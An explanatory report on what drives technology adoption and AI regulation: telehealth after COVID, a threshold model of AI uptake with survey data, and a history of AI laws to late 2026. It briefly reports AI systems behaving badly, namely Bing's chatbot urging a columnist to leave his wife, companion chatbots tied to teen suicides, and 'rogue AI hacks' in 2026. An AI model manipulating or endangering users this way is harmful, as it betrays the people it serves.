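Telehealth, meaning medical appointments by video or phone, surged as remote work did but fell back much further. Before March 2020, Medicare paid for telehealth mainly in rural areas, and patients usually had to travel to an approved clinic to make the call. The government then waived most of these restrictions. *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the share of eligible patients using telehealth rose from 6.9% in the first quarter of 2020 to 46.7% in the second. By the second quarter of 2025 it had fallen to 12.5%. KFF calls this nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but the true increase is probably larger because the baseline, the first quarter of 2020, included the start of the pandemic.

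The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that 48% of people on Medicare used telehealth at least once in 2020, 25% in 2023 and 23% in 2025. But telehealth's share of Medicare outpatient visits, which was more than 40% in the first months of the pandemic, has since settled at about 5%, according to Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*.

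Telehealth also depends on Medicare waivers that Congress has never made permanent, with exceptions such as mental health care. Congress extended the waivers in December 2022, December 2024 and March 2025, but let them lapse on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. In the first 17 days of October, the telehealth share of visits fell by 24% among patients in traditional Medicare. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors not knowing whether Medicare would pay them later. Congress restored the payments retroactively in November. The waivers lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and Congress then extended them to the end of 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*.

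The October 2025 lapse shows that telehealth still depended on the emergency rules after five years of practice. Doctors need insurers to pay for telehealth, whereas firms can keep hybrid work on their own. A review of research on payment laws, *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, found a similar effect in one study of community health centres. Telehealth settled at 42% of their visits where insurers had to pay as much for it as for an in-person visit, and at 29% elsewhere. Other studies in the review found smaller differences or none.

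The emergency rules are also an example of a shock changing regulation. The government relaxed its restrictions within weeks, but Congress has spent years renewing most of the changes without deciding whether to make them permanent. The waivers have bipartisan support, but lawmakers disagree about cost and fraud.

### Would a shock do the same for AI?

Remote work shows that a shock can cause large and lasting adoption where decades of improvements in technology had not. It is a weaker guide to AI, regardless of how the pandemic affected automation and AI themselves.

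Remote-work technology was mature by 2020, so firms had little to gain by waiting for it to improve. AI is still improving quickly and getting cheaper. In the one-firm example, remote work had to earn more than an extra $30,000 a year to repay the switching cost. If a new AI tool earned an extra $20,000 a year now, and improvements raised that by $4,000 each year, it would pass $30,000 in three years without a crisis. A crisis would bring adoption forward by at most three years.

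The pandemic also closed offices for months and affected nearly everyone at once. Few AI-related shocks would last that long or affect so many people at the same time. A labour shortage or a cyberattack might push some firms to use AI, but most such shocks would probably end too soon to justify a large switching cost. AI also needs less coordination than remote work, because one employee can start using a chatbot without waiting for clients or colleagues to do the same, so there is less of a barrier for a shock to remove.

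The effect of a crisis on adoption may depend mostly on whether it makes the old method or the new one look dangerous. The pandemic made in-person work dangerous, so people turned to remote work. An AI accident would make the new technology look dangerous while leaving the old methods available, so it would be more likely to slow adoption than to speed it up.

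## Has AI adoption followed shocks or better technology?

AI use has grown fairly steadily since 2023 without a crisis to force it. In the United States, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau survey data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The capability hypothesis predicts steady growth, but the shape of a growth curve is weak evidence by itself, because either better technology or a shock can produce a sudden rise in use.

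### How steady improvement can look like a shock

Suppose each firm adopts AI once the technology's quality, q, passes a threshold of the firm's own. A firm whose mistakes are cheap might have a low threshold, and one whose mistakes are expensive a high one. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, the share of firms that have adopted is

share adopting = Φ((q − m) ÷ s)

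where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The economic historian Paul David used a model of this kind in 1966 to explain why American farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers. A reaper paid for itself only on a farm that grew enough grain, and the minimum acreage fell when farm wages rose relative to the machine's price.

If m = 5 and s = 1, adoption rises from 2% to 16% to 50% as q rises from 3 to 4 to 5. Quality improves by the same amount in each step, but the first step adds 14 percentage points and the second adds 34. People who lived through the second step would probably look for a special cause, and would easily find one, because some crisis or product launch happens every year.

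A shock changes m instead. A labour shortage, for example, might make firms accept AI tools they would otherwise have rejected. If q stays at 3 and m falls from 5 to 4, adoption rises from 2% to 16%, just as it does when quality improves by one unit. Researchers can't tell the two causes apart from adoption figures alone, because adoption depends only on the gap between q and m. They also need a separate measure of quality or price, or a comparison between firms that the shock hit and firms that it missed.

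The figures are more useful for showing whether a shock had a lasting effect or only brought adoption forward. In the table, quality rises by one unit a year and a shock in year 2 lowers m to 4. In one version, m stays at 4. In the other, it returns to 5 after a year, but firms that have already adopted AI keep using it.

| Year | Quality | No shock | Lasting fall in m | One-year fall in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
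| 1 | 3 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 84% | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 7 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 98% |

The one-year shock makes adoption jump and then level off until the old trend catches up. After the lasting shift, adoption keeps rising but stays just one year ahead of the old trend. If quality had stopped improving at 4, either shock would have left adoption permanently at 50% instead of 16%. Remote work was closer to this case than AI is.

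### Recessions, robots and COVID-19

The best evidence that shocks speed up automation comes from recessions. When sales are low, a firm loses little by stopping work to install new machines, and it may be laying off staff anyway. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the routine jobs lost in the United States since the mid-1980s were lost in downturns. These jobs did not come back when the economy recovered. Routine jobs, such as filing or assembly-line work, follow set procedures and are easier to automate.

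Improving technology alone would not bunch the job losses this way. But a firm that had already automated a task might wait for a recession to cut the workers it no longer needed. The recession would then determine when people lost their jobs but have less effect on when firms adopted the machines.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn ran a stronger test in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), using nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities hit hard by the 2007–09 recession with cities hit less hard. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their skill requirements more, and the difference was still there in 2015. Firms that raised requirements also tended to invest more in equipment. Better technology can't explain the difference between cities, because the same computers were on sale in all of them.

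Other research limits how far this result extends. Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers relaxed their requirements between 2010 and 2014 as workers became scarcer, so some employers had probably been asking for more only because applicants were plentiful. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found no sign in 17 other developed countries that industries more exposed to robots had slower job recoveries after recent recessions, so the American pattern may depend on conditions in the United States.

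COVID-19 had a mixed effect on robot adoption. North American companies ordered about 31,000 robots in 2020, 44,000 in 2022, and 31,000 in 2023, according to the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group. The extra robots from the boom years are presumably still in use, but annual orders returned to their old level. Carmakers were also retooling for electric vehicles at the time, so the pandemic did not cause the whole boom.

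There is no sign that AI adoption surged during the pandemic. In McKinsey's yearly survey, the share of companies using AI was 58% in 2019, 50% in 2020, 56% in 2021 and 50% in 2022. Official surveys, which include many more small firms, found that fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI technologies in 2017 and 3.7% used AI in September 2023. The definitions differ, but a surge between those dates should still be visible in the figures.

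The threshold model may explain why the pandemic spread video calls but not AI. A shock has a large effect only when many firms are already close to adopting, and in 2020 few firms had a use for the AI systems on sale. In the model, with q at 1, lowering m from 5 to 4 raises adoption from almost nothing to only 0.1%.

### What ChatGPT's release changed

In the terms of the threshold model, ChatGPT mainly lowered m, by making existing technology free and easy to try.

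Individuals responded quickly to ChatGPT's release. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-generated text on the discussion site Reddit, found the highest concentration in the first months after it. Researchers took longer to change how they wrote. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked the em dash, which chatbots favour, in medRxiv preprints, medical papers not yet peer reviewed. Its prevalence stayed near 4% for three quarters after ChatGPT appeared, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. The statistical test found no jump at the release date but a sharp change in slope afterwards. Later chatbots may use more dashes than the first ChatGPT did, which would exaggerate the late rise.

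ChatGPT use also grew faster after 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of US adults had used it in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. The figure for 2026 was 44%, though Pew had changed the question.

Estimates of AI adoption by businesses depend on which businesses are counted. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, then rose steadily, passing half by September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and the index excludes the use of free tools. In the official survey, only 3.7% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services ten months after ChatGPT's release.

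Without ChatGPT, adoption might have grown later but in much the same way, and eventually reached about the same level. Google and Anthropic both had unreleased chatbots in 2022, so somebody would probably have released a popular one within a year or two.

### AI use since 2023

The Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, and measured use jumped to about 18%. Firms had not changed what they were doing, so this jump is not evidence of a shock to adoption.

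Short dips in the data can also mislead. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) revisits a widely shared chart from September 2025 that seemed to show AI use at firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% to 12%. Under the wider question, use at such firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The data series may break again, because since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies must use for AI under an executive order.

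Surveys of workers give higher figures, partly because people use AI without their employer's involvement. In a 2025 poll described in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36% of recent AI users had used it for work, but only 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot. Gallup found that 21% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2023 (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026). That share rose from 40% to 45% in the third quarter of 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) and reached 53% by August 2026, though only 16% used it daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). A separate tracker found that use for work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026 (Nordqvist, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 2026).

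Percentage points are a poor way to compare these rates, because the same improvement adds more points in the middle of the curve than near the bottom. Running the threshold model's formula backwards gives a fairer comparison by turning each share into a value of (q − m) ÷ s. A share of 3.7% corresponds to −1.79 and a share of 10% to −1.28, so businesses moved about half a spread closer to adoption in roughly two years.

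| Group | First figure | Last figure | Points per year | Spreads per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, narrow Census question | 3.7% (Sept 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) | 3 | 0.24 |
| Businesses, wider Census question | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 8 | 0.29 |
| Employees, Gallup | 21% (2023) | 53% (Aug 2026) | 10 | 0.28 |
| Employed adults, tracker | 40.7% (Nov 2025) | 45.2% (May 2026) | 9 | 0.23 |

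All four rates in the last column are close together, even though growth in business use looks almost three times as fast in 2026 as before. The figures are therefore consistent with a steady push and no shock. They are rough, because the thresholds may not follow a normal distribution, two readings don't show what happened between them, and a six-month change is small compared with survey error.

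The same calculation gives a baseline for judging future shocks. At this pace, about a third of American businesses would be using AI in October 2027, and half by some point in 2029. Adoption well above that trend would suggest a shock or much faster progress.

In one recent survey, AI use grew about five times as fast as in the table. Weekly use of AI chatbots among US adults rose from 52% to 65% over three months in the first half of 2026, according to SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026). No crisis on the scale of the pandemic occurred during that time.

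### Falling costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, but 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

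*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that AI prices fall by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. AI companies sell some services at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the decline.

In the surveys, use changed by far less than 13-fold. One reason is that many people don't get the lower price. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month at its launch in February 2023 and still did in mid-2025, so subscribers got better models for the same money. Another reason is that the model may be a small part of a firm's total cost, which also includes training staff, connecting the model to company data and checking its output.

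Price differences between models seem to have little effect on how much developers use them. *State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If the same relationship held as prices fell over time, a 13-fold price cut would raise use by no more than 20%. This estimate probably understates the effect of price, since more expensive models are usually better and attract users despite their price. The study also found signs that developers put a model to many more uses once it became very cheap.

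### Does use jump when new models come out?

If quality drives adoption, use should speed up after important model releases. The best evidence for this comes from coding agents, AI systems that can carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of these agents. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had used one by February 2026, although the tools had hardly existed a year earlier.

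Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around the time several rival agents came out. It slowed in the autumn and picked up sharply at the start of 2026, after companies released models with better agentic abilities. However, Robbes and colleagues identified these turning points from the shape of a curve, and AI companies release models so often that almost any turning point will fall close to a release.

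Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead about the effect of a model release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether software developers at one company made extra gains after three model releases. A before-and-after comparison also found an effect just as large in August 2025, a placebo date with no release. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same month removed this problem, and none of the three releases then had a significant effect. However, so few non-users remained that this test could have missed a real effect.

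*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found that changes in firms' online ratings clustered around OpenAI's model releases rather than its price cuts, which suggests that model quality mattered more than price. But it found no effect for two events that combined a release with a price cut, which is hard to explain if new models caused the changes.

New releases may affect which model people use more than whether they use AI. Among Ramp's customers, OpenAI's share levelled off late in 2025, while Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026 and made it the provider that the most customers paid for. Total adoption rose steadily over the same period. Some users also seem to settle on the first model that is good enough for their task. On OpenRouter, about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later,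 a much higher share than among people who started later.

Most people use AI for tasks less demanding than programming, so many of them may not notice a new model. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of users had used AI to look up information in the past week, and 18% had used it for technical work.

### Electrification and slow organisational change

Factories took about 40 years to adopt electric power, and the delay had little to do with the quality of the motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and only slightly more than half in the early 1920s.

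In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which allowed single-storey factories with machines arranged in the order of the work. Building these meant abandoning old factories that were still profitable, so owners waited until those buildings wore out or the business needed to expand.

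A shock may have helped at the end. Paul David and Gavin Wright later argued that the end of mass immigration from Europe after the First World War raised wages, which gave manufacturers a new reason to reorganise. As with remote work, the shock had a large effect because the technology was already good enough.

Firms using AI today resemble the factories that replaced only the engine. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

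*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that people who often use AI at work say they spend less time searching and writing, but most have noticed no difference in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort the job takes. Among employees whose organisation had introduced AI, 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done. Gallup also found that employees with a supportive manager were 1.7 times as likely to use AI often, though managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful.

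The comparison with electricity has limits. Nobody knew in 1900 that the gains would come, and reorganising around AI may not bring similar ones. Gains could also have grown at companies that were already benefiting, even though the figure stayed at 37%. And competition may pass much of the benefit to customers as lower prices, in which case it would not appear in profits.

### When AI forces others to adopt it

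Firms can also adopt AI because other people's use of it makes their existing methods less effective. If attackers use AI to find software flaws, defenders who search by hand fall behind. Anthropic restricted its release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for this reason, giving selected organisations a chance to fix their flaws first. A business faces similar pressure when its rivals use AI to cut prices.

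In the threshold model, a rise in q then also lowers m, because attackers and rivals have the same tools. Suppose m falls by half a unit for each one-unit gain in quality. When q rises from 3 to 4, m falls from 5 to 4.5, and adoption reaches 31% instead of the 16% it would reach if m stayed at 5. A firm that adopts AI after a break-in would call the adoption a response to a crisis, even though the crisis came from a capability gain.

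### Which explanation fits best?

Firms' forecasts are evidence against a large role for shocks, because firms cannot plan for a surprise. In late 2025 just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. Forecasts in 2023 were less accurate because they were too high. Firms expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. This delay fits slow organisational change better than a shock.

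AI incidents have not visibly reduced adoption either. Several AI companies disclosed serious incidents from July 2026 onwards, but Willison's chart shows business use still rising into October. The chart averages six surveys, so it would be slow to show a fall. The incidents had also harmed few ordinary customers.

Capability gains and organisational change are harder to separate, because both would produce a smooth rise in adoption, the first by increasing q and the second by gradually lowering m. The slow pace of adoption suggests that organisations played a large role. Costs fell 13-fold a year while businesses moved only about a quarter of one spread towards adoption, so cheaper and better models do not translate directly into use. But adoption was fastest in programming, where models had improved a great deal and a single developer could start using them without reorganising anything.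 Better technology seems to have been necessary everywhere, and how firms were organised seems to have determined how soon they used it.

The shock hypothesis has barely been tested on modern AI, because no deep recession or pandemic has occurred since ChatGPT's release. The next recession will provide a test. If Hershbein and Kahn's result carries over, AI use should rise faster in the hardest-hit cities, and the difference should persist after they recover.

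## What prompted the AI rules made before 2026?

Few of the main AI rules made before 2026 followed a disaster. The EU spent years preparing its AI Act, China and the United States issued rules within a year of ChatGPT's release, and rivalry with China led the United States to control chip exports. The exceptions are laws on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes, which legislators passed after deaths and scandals involving teenagers.

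Most rules had several causes. The trigger listed for each rule is the event or pressure that best explains why officials acted when they did. The lag is the time between the trigger becoming public and the rule's adoption.

### American AI policy before ChatGPT

Early American AI policy responded more to economic and military competition than to harm. Schiff's study of 63 federal strategy documents counted 274 references to focusing events, nearly 96% of which concerned things like technical advances, business adoption or military rivalry. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes had been in the news.

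Schiff defined focusing events much more loosely than Birkland did, so even a computer's victory in a game could count. One person classified all the documents. Most came from executive agencies, which may leave out scandals that influenced them. Still, 57 of the 63 documents discussed AI ethics in some form. Officials knew about the ethical concerns but seldom connected them with an actual incident.

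The binding rule that best fits this pattern dates from October 2022, when the United States stopped China from buying the most advanced computing chips. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, speculates that American officials may have anticipated ChatGPT. The government's stated reason was China's military use of AI, which explains the export controls without reference to a product release or accident. The United States has revised the controls several times since, and they remain in force.

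Public interest can also draw politicians' attention to AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. A rise of one standard deviation in the public's tweets was associated with 22% more tweets from Congress that week. The effect in the other direction was only about 2%.

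The public had no significant influence on how much Congress tweeted about AI ethics. Ethics grew from almost none to about half of Congress's AI tweets, but only from about 5% to 8% of the public's. Something other than public pressure must have caused most of the growth in Congress. The study did not measure outside events, which could have influenced both groups at once, and people who tweet about AI are not typical voters. It also measured attention rather than legislation, and Congress passed no general AI regulation in those years.

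### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and no accident had forced it to act. An expert group had been working on AI ethics since 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation in 2019, shortly before she became Commission president.

The proposal sorted AI systems by how people use them. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because one model can have thousands of uses. National governments included rules for general-purpose AI in their joint position of 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to influence those rules. The European Parliament pushed for stronger duties in 2023, and the final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release therefore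 led to stronger rules in one part of a law that was already being negotiated.

*When Politicians Talk AI* found that discussion of AI in the legislatures of the United States, the EU, Singapore and Switzerland rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. But CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer that found the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. Members talked about AI more often but kept describing it as a technology that coordinated rules could govern.

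The EU has since delayed much of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, the EU amended the law in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. One reason was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. Most high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

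Worries about competitiveness also contributed to the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much and complains that the Omnibus delayed it without fixing it. The institution hypothesis can explain the delay as well as the law itself, since the Act depended on standards bodies that worked more slowly than legislators had assumed.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers strengthened in response to ChatGPT, took effect on schedule in August 2025. The high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal come into force more than two years later.

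### China's generative AI measures

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version in July. ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but Chinese companies were releasing competitors, starting with Baidu's Ernie Bot in March. The release of more capable AI prompted the rules, and there was no accident or victim.

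The regulator could move fast because it did not need a legislative vote and had already written many of the rules it needed. The 2023 measures reused the registration and security reviews from its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and built on the deep synthesis rules of November 2022.

The final text was milder than the draft, which had required AI output to be true and accurate. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems they do not offer to the public. The measures are officially "interim", but the regulator has built on them, for example with rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

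### The US executive order and the Bletchley summit

In the United States, a chatbot conversation drew more attention than any accident. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, produced messages declaring love for a *New York Times* columnist and urging him to leave his wife. A former congressional staffer, writing for IDDP (2024), a research institute at George Washington University, recalls that no earlier technology story had caught lawmakers' attention the same way, and also notes that Congress already had dozens of relevant proposals before it.

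At a hearing in May 2023, senators discussed licensing AI developers and creating a new federal agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged them to regulate AI. The number of AI bills in Congress grew quickly. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha counts 204 bills between 2021 and 2024 and tentatively attributes the surge to ChatGPT. Very few passed.

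President Joe Biden acted without Congress in October 2023, when he issued an executive order requiring companies to report safety tests for any model trained with more computing power than a set threshold, which no known model had yet reached. The order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release and lasted less than 15 months, because President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval. Ha notes that presidents can act faster than Congress but that legislation is more binding.

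Britain followed a similar course. In March 2023 the government published a plan that left AI to existing regulators, although *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the government acknowledged ChatGPT might change the balance. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration was not binding, and Britain still had no general AI law.

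The summit's most lasting products were the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States each announced to test advanced models. Both survived changes of government, but with new names and priorities. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre was to focus more on promoting innovation, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) by R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation.

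The summits also moved away from safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how the Seoul summit of May 2024 produced safety commitments from 16 companies but added innovation to the agenda. Competition with China then gave Western governments a reason to speed up, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", Altman said that requiring government approval before releasing AI systems would be "disastrous". R1 helped turn politicians against regulation two years after an earlier capability release had helped start the movement for it.

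### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

Frontier AI laws cover only the developers of the most advanced models. California's legislature passed the first such bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and made it easier for the state to sue after a disaster. No AI system had caused such a disaster, and the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, was responding to warnings about future models.

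Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people would use them. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53.

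New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

These laws show that a state can regulate frontier AI without a victim or a particular product launch to prompt it. But the strictest version failed, and the rules that passed mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The lack of a victim may have contributed to this outcome, since opponents could call the dangers hypothetical, but the industry's importance to California's economy could explain it just as well.

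SB 53 took effect in January 2026 but did not cover that year's first major AI hacking incident (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, he announced the next steps (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

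Federal opposition has not removed the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold federal funds. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat, and that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

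### Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, followed the deaths of users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. The case became widely known that October, when his mother sued. California legislators introduced a bill, SB 243, in January 2025. While they were debating it, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

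The law requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to software. New York had adopted a similar law in May 2025. Both laws address the harm that had just occurred, as the shock hypothesis predicts. But the deaths did not lead to every rule campaigners wanted. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

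Harm to specific people also prompted deepfake laws. In October 2023, a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry in Texas used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and other girls and spread them online. Berry campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in June 2024 and Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Most states already had laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, so Congress had a model to copy.

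Cruz's role shows that politicians who generally oppose AI regulation can support a rule that protects a particular girl from harm. He chaired the "Winning the AI Race" hearing, where he called for removing restraints on the industry, 11 days before his own deepfake law took effect. Trump's order against state AI laws made a similar exception, because the federal law it proposed to replace them would have left child safety rules in place.

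South Korea moved much faster than the United States. In August 2024 journalists exposed chat groups sharing sexual deepfakes of students and teachers, and by late September the National Assembly had made it a crime even to watch such material.

The EU, too, made an exception while loosening its rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The EU added the ban through the same Omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of such images in early 2026. The ban took effect this December.

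### Which American states pass AI laws?

National events cannot explain why some states acted and others did not, because legislators in every state could read about ChatGPT and the same AI scandals. Local politics and resources explain more of the difference. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 state bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. The most active states either leaned Democratic and had younger populations, or had high incomes and a Democratic governor. They conclude that a state needs both the money and the political will to regulate. However, they counted introduced bills, most of which fail. Virginia Commonwealth University found that states passed only 142 of nearly 900 AI bills proposed between 2019 and 2024.

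*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers state AI laws passed from 2018 to 2022. States under Democratic control adopted more AI laws, and Democratic legislators were more likely to vote for bills that protect consumers. States adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was rising. Parinandi and colleagues suggest this was because politicians did not want to seem indifferent to people's jobs.

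The economic result complicates the crisis view because it suggests that some crises hold AI rules back. The study period includes the pandemic, when unemployment soared and legislatures had more urgent work. This would fit Baumgartner and colleagues' argument that a crisis in one area raises the threshold for action in others.

Parinandi told the Niskanen Center that states did not seem to copy each other's laws in this period. The later frontier AI laws of California and New York resemble each other, which suggests that this has changed.

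ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the committees that states set up to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 that had published reports. Seventeen dated from 2023 or 2024. Fifteen reports gave responsible governance as a motive, 11 gave economic growth and ten gave better government services. None discussed the risk that AI systems might pursue goals of their own, and only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. ChatGPT's release prompted officials to study AI in general but did not make them concentrate on catastrophic risks.

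### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Main trigger | Lag | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls (2022) | Rivalry with China | No single event | In force, revised several times |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Slow agenda-building | Three years from proposal to adoption | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Earlier drafts, then ChatGPT | 18 months | In force |
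| China's generative AI measures (2023) | ChatGPT and Chinese rivals | 7 months | In force |
| US executive order (2023) | ChatGPT and later models | 11 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | ChatGPT and later models | 11 months | Never binding; later summits broadened the agenda |
| UK and US safety institutes (2023) | ChatGPT and later models | 11 months | Operating under new names |
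| California SB 1047 (2024) | Expected risks from future models | No single event | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Expected risks; veto of SB 1047 | 12 months from the veto | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Expected risks from future models | No single event | Takes effect in January 2027 |
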